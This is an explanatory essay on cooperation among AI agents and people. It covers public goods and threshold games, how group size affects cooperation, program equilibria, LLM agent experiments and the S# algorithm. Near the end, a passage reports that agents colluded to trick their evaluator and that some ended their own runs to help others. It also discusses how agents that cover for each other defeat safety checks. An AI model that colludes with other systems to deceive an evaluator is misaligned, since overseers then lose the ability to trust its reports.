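# Whether AI agents cooperate better than people when thousands of them compete

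## What the question asks and the games used to test it

Research on cooperation among AI systems asks whether programs with partly conflicting goals can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. The idea that they might do so more reliably than people reached a wide audience in March 2017, when the magazine *Science* published *Computers learn to cooperate better than humans* (Snow, 2017), a story about an algorithm called S#. By the end of a set of repeated games, pairs of machines were cooperating almost 100% of the time and pairs of people about 60%. All of those games had two players, and *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), the research paper behind the story, left games with more players to future work.

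To extend the claim to thousands of competing agents, a researcher would need games in which many players affect one another's payoffs at once and each can still gain by being selfish. The agents would also have to cope with systems unlike themselves, since thousands of users will not all run the same program. People would have to play the same games in groups of the same size, because otherwise there would be no human results to compare with the agents' results.

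### The players

In game theory, an agent is anything that selects actions according to a strategy, a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. This definition covers both main kinds of AI system that researchers have tested.

A reinforcement learner starts with little or no information about how to play. It tries an action, receives a reward, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that have earned high rewards. This can be slow. Crandall and colleagues note that many learning algorithms form cooperative relationships only after thousands of rounds, if at all.

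An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that chooses the actions in a game or task. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) sent each model a prompt every round with the rules, every player's past contributions and a request for a move, then read the move from the last line of the reply. The model does not change between rounds, so it can adapt only by reading the history in its prompt. Its habits come from training that ended before the game began. Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words before play started and then turn it into computer code, which played all twenty rounds. This makes games with hundreds of players practical. The code can react to what other players do, but the model cannot revise it during the game.

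### The games

Most of the games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. A player cooperates by choosing the action that helps the group but earns them less, and defects by choosing the one that earns them more at the group's expense. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. In the version below, which Crandall and colleagues used for some of their simulations, the first number in each cell is the row player's points and the second is the column player's.

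| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. When the game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in the next round, so cooperating can be the better choice, provided the players do not know which round is the last.

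The public goods game extends the dilemma to any number of players. Each of *n* players holds one unit and either pays it into a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor *k*, and everyone receives an equal share whether or not they paid. If *c* players cooperate, then

payoff = *k* × *c* / *n*, plus 1 if the player defects.

With *k* = 2 and four players, each player gets 2 × 4 / 4 = 2 if all cooperate. If one defects, the three cooperators each get 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5 and the defector gets 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. If all defect, each gets 1. A player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back (the private return, *k* / *n*), and the other three players also get half a unit each. The contributor therefore loses 0.5 overall, while the group's total rises by 1. The dilemma exists whenever *k* is greater than 1 and smaller than *n*.

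In Willis and colleagues' threshold game, every player gets a benefit *k* only if at least *m* players pay, and each player who does not pay also keeps one unit. Experiments with people have used a more complex version called the collective-risk dilemma. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its original rules. Six people receive €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group reaches its €120 target, everyone keeps what they did not pay. If it falls short, a simulated climate catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the session.

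Whether the target is worth reaching depends on that probability, *p*. An equal split costs each player €20 and leaves €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps €40 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of €40(1 − *p*), which falls below €20 once *p* exceeds one half. Huynh and colleagues, who gave language models the same rules, show that above this point an exact equal split is an equilibrium, because a player who withheld its €20 would make the group miss the target and would itself keep less than €20 on average. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, whatever the risk. Players are tempted to let others pay, but they also have to work out whether the others will.

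When a shared resource regrows, what players take now also affects how much they can take later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation built for language models, in which five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. If each fisher takes 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100. If one fisher takes 15 instead, the lake recovers only to 90, and the group must cut the next month's catch to 40 tons, or 8 each, to bring it back to 100. Over the two months, the greedy fisher lands 23 tons instead of 20, the other four land 18 each, and the group lands 5 tons less in total.

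A coordination game has no such temptation, since everyone gains by making the same choice, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether groups of up to 1,000 LLM agents would all settle on the same one of two arbitrary opinions. An agent gave nothing up by joining the majority. Members of a team with a single goal don't face the temptation either, because they all succeed or fail together. Success in either setting is evidence that agents are good at working together, but it doesn't show what they would do if cooperating meant giving something up.

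### The measures

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, which *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) defines as the proportion of cooperative choices that agents make in each round. Another is total payoff, the sum of what all players earn over the whole game. Totals from different games are hard to compare, so Willis and colleagues convert them into welfare efficiency:

welfare efficiency = (total − worst possible total) / (best possible total − worst possible total).

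The result runs from 0 to 1. In two-player games the choice of measure may matter little. In one of their studies with people, Crandall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.909 between players' earnings and the share of rounds in which both cooperated. With more players the measures can give different results, as the arithmetic shows for one round with four players, *k* = 2 and a threshold of two payers.

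| Players who pay | Cooperation rate | Public goods total | Public goods efficiency | Threshold total | Threshold efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 25% | 5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 6 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 7 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100% | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.71 |

In the public goods game, each extra contributor adds one unit to the total, so efficiency equals the cooperation rate. In the threshold game, the best outcome has half the players contributing, and every contributor beyond the second wastes a unit. The worst outcome is one contributor too few, which is worse than nobody contributing. People do end up in this position. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) reports that most of the human groups in the original climate experiment missed the target by a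 small margin.

In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, groups of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of xAI's Grok 4.20 both reached the funding target in every game, but they wasted very different amounts. The Gemini groups lost 21% of the best attainable payoff, mostly by paying when the risk was too low to justify it. The Grok groups lost 80%, mostly by continuing to pay into a fund that was already full.

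Getting others to cooperate can also take more resources than the cooperation produces. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) analyses peer and institutional incentives in a mathematical model of the prisoner's dilemma and finds that high cooperation can coincide with a fall in total welfare. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) recommends that benchmarks prioritise welfare over how often agents cooperate.

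A total doesn't show how evenly the players share it or whether the resource lasts, so Piatti and colleagues also track survival time, individual gains, efficiency, equality and overuse. Agents running on Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. They scored 16.7% on efficiency because they harvested 100 units, when a year of careful use would have yielded 600. They scored 90.7% on equality because they divided those 100 units almost evenly.

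### Group size and population size

"Thousands of agents" can refer to group size, the number of players who affect each other's payoffs in one game, or to population size, the total number of agents from which an experiment draws its groups. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) covers 972 LLM agents, but they played in groups of ten. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues placed 625 agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with about four neighbours. Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 512 users whose agents played in groups of 4 or 64. In separate tests, they ran single games with up to 256 players.

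Group size and population size have different effects. Group size can change the incentive to contribute. With *k* fixed at 2, the private return falls from 0.5 in a group of four to about 0.03 in a group of 64. An experimenter can prevent this by raising *k* along with *n*. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) does so, holding the private return at 0.4, and varies the size of the group and of the surrounding community separately. In communities of 12 agents, it found no evidence that its main effects on contributions differed between groups of three, four and six. Its overall results suggest that the two sizes disrupt different aspects of how norms form. Population size matters especially when users copy whichever system earns more. When Huynh and colleagues simulated such copying with a high risk of catastrophe, one model came to dominate a population of six and a different model came to dominate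 a population of 30, even though every game had six players.

### What a fair comparison with people needs

To show that AI agents cooperate better than people, a study must compare them with people who played the same game, for comparable stakes, with the same information and in groups of the same size.

Games with the same name can have different payoffs, so a fair comparison of AI agents and people must keep the payoffs the same. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the rules, payoffs and networks of an earlier experiment with human participants, but replaced the participants with language models. In that version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who meets a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so the incentive to defect is weaker than in the table above. The models' cooperation rates can be compared with those of the people who played under the same payoffs, but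 they are a poor guide to how models or people would play under different ones.

Stakes are harder to match, because the people in the climate experiment could lose real euros, while a language model has only the stakes described in its prompt. Huynh and colleagues did not give the model a goal in their standard prompt. They also ran the game with no risk of catastrophe, so that contributions protected nothing. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed an average of 18 of its 40 units under a neutrally worded prompt, but it contributed 0.3 when the prompt added that only its own final cash payoff mattered. A researcher could report either figure as the model's willingness to cooperate.

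Players' information includes who the other players are and whether they can talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites several studies in which people cooperated less when they knew their partner was an AI. Crandall and colleagues hid the partner's identity and found that letting players exchange messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between people. Comparing machines that can exchange messages with people who cannot would confuse the effect of the messages with a difference between machines and people.

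Machines also tend to have an advantage over people because many experiments use self-play, in which all the players are copies of one system, whereas the people in a group are strangers with different habits. The near-perfect cooperation in the 2017 story came from S# playing S#. Huynh and colleagues point out that self-play cannot distinguish an agent that weighs the situation from one that follows a fixed rule, since both can make the same moves when all the players are alike.

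De Marzo and colleagues compare the group sizes of their agents with Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 200 relationships. No people took part in the task itself, so the study does not measure how large a human group could agree on one of two arbitrary opinions under the same rules.

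## Why cooperation breaks down more easily in large groups

In a single round of the public goods game, each player earns more by keeping its unit, whether the group has four members or a thousand. The usual explanation for why players might still cooperate is that they will meet again, so a player who defects today risks losing the others' cooperation tomorrow. In theory this works in groups of any size, but it requires players to make almost no mistakes and to see what all the others did, and both become less likely as the group grows.

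### How repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium

The central result is the folk theorem. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives the version for a game that repeats without a known end and in which everyone sees every move. If players care enough about the future, almost any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the worst payoff the others could hold it to. Universal cooperation is one such outcome, but universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that players will settle on it.

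How much players must care about the future depends on the game. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one, which can also stand for the probability that there is a next round. Suppose everyone in the public goods game contributes until someone defects, and from then on nobody contributes. While all contribute, each earns *k* per round. A player who defects keeps one unit but loses the *k* / *n* it would have got back from the pot, a gain of 1 − *k* / *n*. In every later round it earns 1 instead of *k*. Adding up those losses with their weights gives (*k* − 1) × δ / (1 − δ), so contributing is worthwhile if

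1 − *k* / *n* ≤ (*k* − 1) × δ / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*n* − *k*) / (*k*(*n* − 1)).

With *k* = 2, the required weight is 0.33 for four players, 0.49 for 64 and 0.50 for 1,000. It never exceeds 1 / *k*, however large the group, so impatience is not the main obstacle. Wolitzky makes the same point about repeated games in general, writing that if everyone sees every move, the only obvious reason larger groups should find cooperation harder is the problem of getting everyone to play the same equilibrium.

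The effect of group size is also hard to test by itself. With *k* fixed at 2, the private return *k* / *n* shrinks as the group grows, so a contributor gives up half a unit in a group of four and almost the whole unit in a group of 1,000. If an experimenter finds less cooperation in the larger group, the cause may be the smaller private return rather than the number of players.

Holding the private return fixed at 0.5 creates the opposite problem, because cooperation becomes easier to sustain as the group grows. *k* has to rise to 32 for 64 players and 500 for 1,000, so full cooperation earns each player far more than it did in the small group. The required weight on the next round then falls from 0.33 to 0.016 and 0.001. An experimenter would have to run both versions to learn how group size affects cooperation.

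### What mistakes do to a large group

The analysis so far assumes that nobody defects by accident. Suppose instead that each player tries to cooperate but independently defects by mistake in 1% of rounds. With *n* players, the probability that a round passes without any defection is 0.99 to the power *n*. On average, the first mistake comes in about round 25 with four players, round 2 with 64 and round 1 with 1,000.

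Mistakes also weaken the incentive to cooperate before any have occurred. A player's defection changes what happens later only if nobody else makes a mistake in the same round, because a mistake would trigger the punishment anyway. The condition above therefore keeps the same form, but with δ multiplied by the probability of an error-free round. The table shows the result for *k* = 2.

| Players | Private return | Required δ without mistakes | Probability of an error-free round | Required δ with 1% mistakes |
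| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.00004 | no value is enough |

With more than 70 players, this strategy is not an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Raising *k* to keep the private return at 0.5 does not make it an equilibrium for the group of 1,000 either.

The group could be more forgiving and stop cooperating only after more than 20 defections in a round. With a thousand players and a 1% error rate, about ten would defect by mistake each round, and mistakes alone would exceed the limit in only about one round in 670. But a deliberate defector would push the count over the limit only when exactly 20 others defect by mistake, which happens in about one round in 560. The threat of ending cooperation therefore deters such a player only if δ is above 0.999. With a limit of ten, a deliberate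 defection would push the count over in about one round in eight, but mistakes alone would do so in about four rounds out of ten, so cooperation would end too soon for players to give up the gain from defecting to preserve it.

Wolitzky reports a general result behind this example. When players make random errors and the group can only reward or punish all its members together, δ has to approach 1 almost exponentially fast as the group grows. Punishing individuals is much less demanding, but it requires information about them. Cooperation then depends on how impatient the players are compared with the number of bits of information available per player. That number shrinks as the group grows if everyone sees only one overall figure, such as the pollution in a shared water source, but not if a system records each player's actions.

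Biologists reached a similar conclusion with models in which nobody reasons about equilibria and strategies that earn more become more common. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1988 that repeated interaction does not lead self-interested agents to evolve reciprocity in large groups. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) wrote in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that existing models still made altruistic cooperation among non-relatives stable only in small groups. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* simulated a family of strategies that includes a many-player form of tit-for-tat. These strategies did about as well in small groups as in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, but their success depended critically on group size.

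*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* lists additions to the model that can change its prediction, including contribution thresholds, punishment, institutions, voluntary participation and networks. So the models do not rule out cooperation in large groups of people or machines, but they imply that something besides repetition has to support it.

### How strangers can sustain cooperation

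Members of a large population can also play in pairs. Each game then has only two players, but a player who cheats one partner may never meet that partner again, so the partner may have no chance to punish the cheating. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that third parties can punish it instead, even when each player knows only what happened in its own games.

Punishment spreads like an epidemic. Everyone starts by cooperating and switches to defecting after meeting a defector, so defection passes from partner to partner until someone defects against the player who started it. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so the punishment needs at least 10 rounds to reach everyone in a population of 1,000, and at least 20 in a population of a million. The minimum grows slowly with population size, and reasonably patient players would still find cheating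 unprofitable. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) extended the idea to games in which players are reluctant to switch to the punishment until they believe many others have switched.

One accidental defection is enough to set off the same epidemic. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that players can limit the damage by restarting cooperation from time to time, for example when everyone sees the same random signal. Wolitzky notes that this works when mistakes are rare enough for the size of the population, but not when the population grows and each member's error rate stays the same.

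Players who always defect do more lasting harm. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that if each member of an anonymous population has even a small fixed chance of being such a player, average payoffs in a large enough population are close to what they would be if everyone defected, even when players are patient. A selfish player who always defects looks just like one more of these players, and one more hardly changes how anyone behaves in a large population.

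Cooperation is easier when players know something about the strangers they meet, but it matters what they know. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector, and suppose a player's record lists only its own past moves. The player will cooperate with cooperators only if a good record is worth at least 2 points, and will defect against defectors only if it is worth at most 1. No value satisfies both conditions, because the record shows the same defection whether the player cheated a cooperator or punished a defector. In an effectively infinite population with such records, the only equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers its own strategy is universal defection.

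Adding the partner's moves to the record solves this. In one scheme Wolitzky describes, a player stays in good standing as long as both players cooperated or both defected in each of its past games. Two players in good standing cooperate, and any other pair defects. Patient players then cooperate in every round, and a version of the scheme still works with small amounts of noise.

Researchers still disagree about whether reputation could support cooperation among very many people. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, modelled people who belong to a smaller and a larger group at once. They found that under a range of realistic conditions, reputation in the smaller group undermines reputation in the larger one. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*,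 replied that in the model's second stage people can help only members of their own group, and questioned how much of the result depends on that restriction. AI agents acting for a family, a firm and a country could face the same competing reputations, so a system for recording their behaviour would not guarantee cooperation by itself.

Stable neighbours can also limit how many others each player must watch, however large the group. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups of about 39 people played a public goods game. After each round, every person also played a prisoner's dilemma with the two people next to them in a ring. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the common pot, and low contributors gave more to the pot after both neighbours defected on them.

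Cooperation in a network can also collapse abruptly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As the model's parameters changed gradually, the largest set of players who could sustain cooperation jumped from everyone to no one.

### Programs that read each other

All these arrangements respond to a defection after it has happened, but a program could in principle detect one beforehand by reading another program's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for this setting in 2004, though others had described the idea as early as 1984. Each player submits a program, which reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

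Suppose 1,000 players play a public goods game once, with *k* = 2, and each submits the program "cooperate if every other program is identical to mine; otherwise defect". All the programs match, so all cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits a different program, the other 999 programs defect. That player then earns 1 if its program defects and 0.002 if it cooperates, so it is worse off for switching. This doesn't require patience or memory, and the argument is the same for four players as for 1,000.

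Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves stop cooperating if they differ in any way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment in a copy, which doesn't affect what the program does, is enough to make the original defect against it. If each of 1,000 users has a 1% chance of running a slightly different version, the chance that all the programs match is 0.00004, the same as the chance of a round without mistakes. Users with different goals also have good reasons to run different programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of charitable funds whose AI systems contain code specific to each fund's causes.

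One repair is to compare what programs do rather than how they are written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. It isn't obvious what two such programs do when they meet, since whether each cooperates depends on what it can prove about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, provides the answer. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, since each would find it. So the proof exists, and if the maximum length is large enough, the programs find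 it and cooperate.

DupocBot cooperates with a program whose code differs from its own if it can prove that the program will cooperate, and no opponent can exploit DupocBot. A program that instead cooperates unless it finds proof that its opponent will defect is less safe. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by proving that, in their own formal system, such a program cooperates with DupocBot while DupocBot defects.

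Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler fix in 2019 that needs no proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright, and each program back up the chain copies that move. With the payoffs from the first section, a player who always defects against this program earns on average 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 points, compared with 3 for cooperating.

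The simulation approach fails when more opponents are simply added. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that with three players, each program simulates two others, so each simulation starts almost two more on average and the number keeps growing. By the same arithmetic, each simulation would start about 989 more with 1,000 players. To stop the growth, each program would have to cooperate outright about 99.9% of the time, which would make it easy to exploit.

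*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proposes a third repair, which replaces the test for identical code with a measure of how similar two programs are. This is closer to what users of commercial AI agents could know, since they may learn that two agents run on the same model without seeing either one's code.

Duclaux and colleagues study two players who have partial information about each other's programs. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For the same reason, testing an agent before dealing with it deters cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from the real interaction. In the researchers' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, giving programs more information about each other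 increased cooperation, both in equilibrium and when more successful programs spread through a population.

### The case for optimism and the case for caution

Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that game theory for advanced AI should make use of the ways AI agents differ from people, and readable code is only one of these differences.

Binding commitments can also help players cooperate. Two players can remove their own harmful options step by step, each checking that the other has taken its step before taking the next. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this with nuclear disarmament and suggest that programmers could do it by adding code that rules out certain strategies. This can fail because a player may gain by stopping partway. Computing whether a given game allows a successful sequence is also hard in general.

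AI agents may also face exact copies of themselves, which people never do. If all 1,000 players in the public goods game run the same program on the same input and the program uses no randomness, they all make the same choice. Each earns 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Philosophers disagree about whether the program should cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so it favours cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and one copy's choice does not cause the others', so it recommends defecting.

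The more pressing problem for a designer is that most agents will be near-copies of each other, with different instructions and histories. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, the philosophical literature discusses near-copies only informally. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common learning method behaved more like a causal reasoner, and other work on methods that learn to behave like evidential reasoners. Agents that share a design therefore won't necessarily cooperate with each other.

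The same paper shows that agents can end up with a poor result even when their goals are almost the same. In its example, two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the overall quality. Both care mainly about overall quality, but each gets a small bonus for choosing the lower number. If both choose 7, each earns 9. An agent that drops to 6 earns 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is 0 for both, where each earns 2.

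*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the ways groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Its seven risk factors include information asymmetries, selection pressures, network effects, and commitment and trust. However, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, lists commitment among the abilities agents need to cooperate. It also names exclusion and coercion as possible downsides of such abilities.

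In the threshold game from the first section, commitment can do both. Four players each hold one unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least two of them contribute their unit. Suppose two players bind themselves in advance never to contribute. The other two now do best by contributing, since each ends up with 2 instead of 1, while the two who committed get 3 each. The group reaches its best total of 10, but only the players who didn't commit give up their units. If three players rush to make the same commitment, the threshold is out of reach and all four end up with 1. Agents could make either outcome more likely if they can bind themselves faster or more firmly than people.

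Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the game. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system checking another, which fails if the two cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports that OpenAI's agents worked together to trick their evaluator in the 2026 incidents involving the company Hugging Face, and that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. They therefore treat mutual cooperation in their experiments as a model of collusion, and suggest that designers control how much agents can learn about one another. Limiting that information would weaken harmful agreements, but the programs in this section also need it to cooperate on anything useful.

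## S#, an algorithm compared with people in two-player games

Cooperation is easier to sustain in a two-player game than in a large group because each player can see who defected and punish that player alone. For more than forty years, researchers have been looking for programs that cooperate well in pairs.

### Axelrod's tournaments and tit for tat

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Anatol Rapoport entered the simplest program, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit for tat won, and it won again in a second tournament, for which some entrants had written programs specifically to beat it. Those programs did badly against each other.

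Tit for tat can never outscore its partner, but it won on total points because it did well with programs that would cooperate and lost little to those that wouldn't.

A strategy's success also depends on the other entrants. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. It did much worse in the second because more aggressive programs exploited its delay in retaliating. Tit for tat performs badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and with the payoffs from the first section each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A variant called generous tit for tat can stop this cycle by occasionally cooperating after a defection.

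### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 games

Crandall and colleagues tested 25 algorithms on all 144 types of game in which two players each choose between two actions and neither values any two outcomes equally. These include the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The algorithms played games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds.

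The researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures. The first three were an algorithm's average payoff over all games and partners, the share of partners against which it earned more than any other algorithm, and its worst relative score. The fourth was how widely it was used in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread over 10,000 generations. The last two were based on its performance in elimination tournaments. The table shows the results for seven of the 25 algorithms.

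| Algorithm | How it plays | Rank on average payoff (100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds) | Mean rank on all six measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S++ | Switches between a set of strategies | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | Holds out for the larger share | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4.8 |
| MBRL-1 | Learns a model of its partner and responds to it | 6 / 6 / 10 | 8.5 |
| Generalised tit for tat | Rewards cooperation and punishes defection | 11 / 14 / 22 | 15.3 |
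| Exp3 | Minimises regret over past choices | 19 / 23 / 11 | 17.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats a move that paid well, otherwise changes it | 9 / 17 / 24 | 17.6 |
| Random | Chooses at random | 24 / 25 / 25 | 24.4 |

S++, which Crandall published in 2014, ranked first or second on every measure at every game length. Generalised tit for tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of games, and it fell further behind in long games because it doesn't adapt to its partner. Regret minimisation, the central method in champion poker programs, also did poorly.

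All these measures are based on an algorithm's own payoff, so a high rank doesn't mean its partners did well too. Bully came third or better on average payoff at every game length by pressing for unequal outcomes. S++ also took advantage of weaker learners when it could.

S++ was less successful with people. In an early study, people played four games of at least 50 rounds with S++, with MBRL-1 or with each other. When a person played with S++, both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

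### How S# chooses its moves

Crandall and colleagues then added messages to S++ and called the result S#. Without messages, the two algorithms are identical.

Before play begins, S# uses the game's description, including both players' payoffs, to compute a set of strategies, which the researchers call experts. It first works out several compromises the players could reach. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, both could cooperate and get 3 points each, or one could always cooperate while the other defects, which gives them 0 and 5 points. They could also alternate between outcomes, such as these two, which would give one player an average of 4 points and the other 1.5.

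S# selects five compromises that range from fair to lopsided and builds two strategies from each. One plays its part in the compromise. The other, a trigger strategy, also punishes a partner that breaks the compromise, until the partner has lost more than it gained. Suppose the compromise is mutual cooperation and the partner defects, earning 5 instead of 3. S# then defects for two rounds, in which the partner can earn at most 1 per round. The partner's total over the three rounds is at most 7, compared with 9 if it had kept cooperating. S# also has three other strategies, including one that guarantees the best worst-case payoff and one that learns from the partner's behaviour, for a total of 13.

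To choose among them, S# keeps a running figure for the payoff per round that it treats as achievable, called its aspiration level. It considers only strategies whose highest expected payoff is at least that high. If the partner has proposed a plan, it narrows the list further to strategies that fit the proposal, unless none of them meets the aspiration level. It then picks one and follows it for *m* rounds, after which it updates the aspiration level:

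new aspiration = λ<sup>m</sup> × old aspiration + (1 − λ<sup>m</sup>) × average payoff over the last *m* rounds,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes. The process then repeats with the new level.

Suppose the aspiration starts at 4 points and each update gives recent payoffs a weight of 10%. If both players keep defecting and earn 1 point per round, the aspiration falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97. Strategies that offer mutual cooperation, worth 3 points, become available after the fourth update.

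This helps explain how two copies of S++ behave in Chicken. Each first tries to get the larger share, fails because the other is doing the same, and switches to a fair strategy. Against Bully, which does not give way, S++ learns to accept the smaller share. The rule for picking a strategy also selects one with a high enough payoff instead of continually searching for a better one, so S# tends to keep cooperating once both players have started.

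### What the messages do

Before each round, both players can send messages from a fixed list of 19. They send them at the same time, so neither can read the other's messages before choosing their own. Sending a message carries no penalty and does not bind the sender, so economists call these messages cheap talk.

S# chooses its messages based on its current strategy and what has just happened. With a trigger strategy, it proposes a plan and threatens to punish any departure from it. It praises a partner who follows the plan. If the partner profits by departing from the plan, S# announces a punishment, sends gloating messages while carrying it out, then sends a message of forgiveness and proposes the plan again. *Let's make a deal*, a news release from Crandall's university, BYU, gives "Sweet. We are getting rich!" and "You will pay for that!" as examples of its messages.

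S#'s messages describe the strategy it is actually using, so a partner can usually rely on them, but this also makes S# easier to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner could keep proposing cooperation and then defect each time S# accepted. To limit the damage, S# considers the partner's proposals less often as the partner breaks more of them, and it stops sending messages if the partner repeatedly ignores S#'s proposals.

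### The experiments with people

Across three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game called Alternator through a screen that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. The researchers counted a round as mutual cooperation if the players followed the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the payoffs they could each guarantee themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players cooperate.

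Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between a person and S# and between two people. The table combines the paper's comparisons with the figures Snow gives for the end of the games.

| Pair | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | About half the rate with messages | About 60% by the end |
| A person and S# | About half the rate with messages | Similar to two people |
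| Two copies of S# | Similar to two people with messages | Almost 100% by the end |

Participants rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and many could not tell which they were playing. S# sent more threats and insults and less praise than people did.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the advantage of S# pairs over human pairs to two human habits. Many people defected after a run of mutual cooperation, and almost every time, they ended up earning less. People also broke promises. Crandall told the online magazine Inverse that about half of the participants failed to follow through on a proposal at some point in the interaction. The share of promises broken could have been much smaller than half.

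The researchers estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if nobody had abandoned established cooperation or broken a promise. The estimate assumes that the players would otherwise have behaved the same way. But people who expected their partners to keep every promise might have made different promises, so the estimate is better evidence of where human cooperation broke down than of how well honest people would do.

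Crandall said in the BYU release that S# is "programmed to not lie" and that it learns to maintain cooperation once it has begun. Its honesty was therefore built in, not learned through play. Pairs of S++ cooperated about as often as people who could talk, even though they exchanged no messages.

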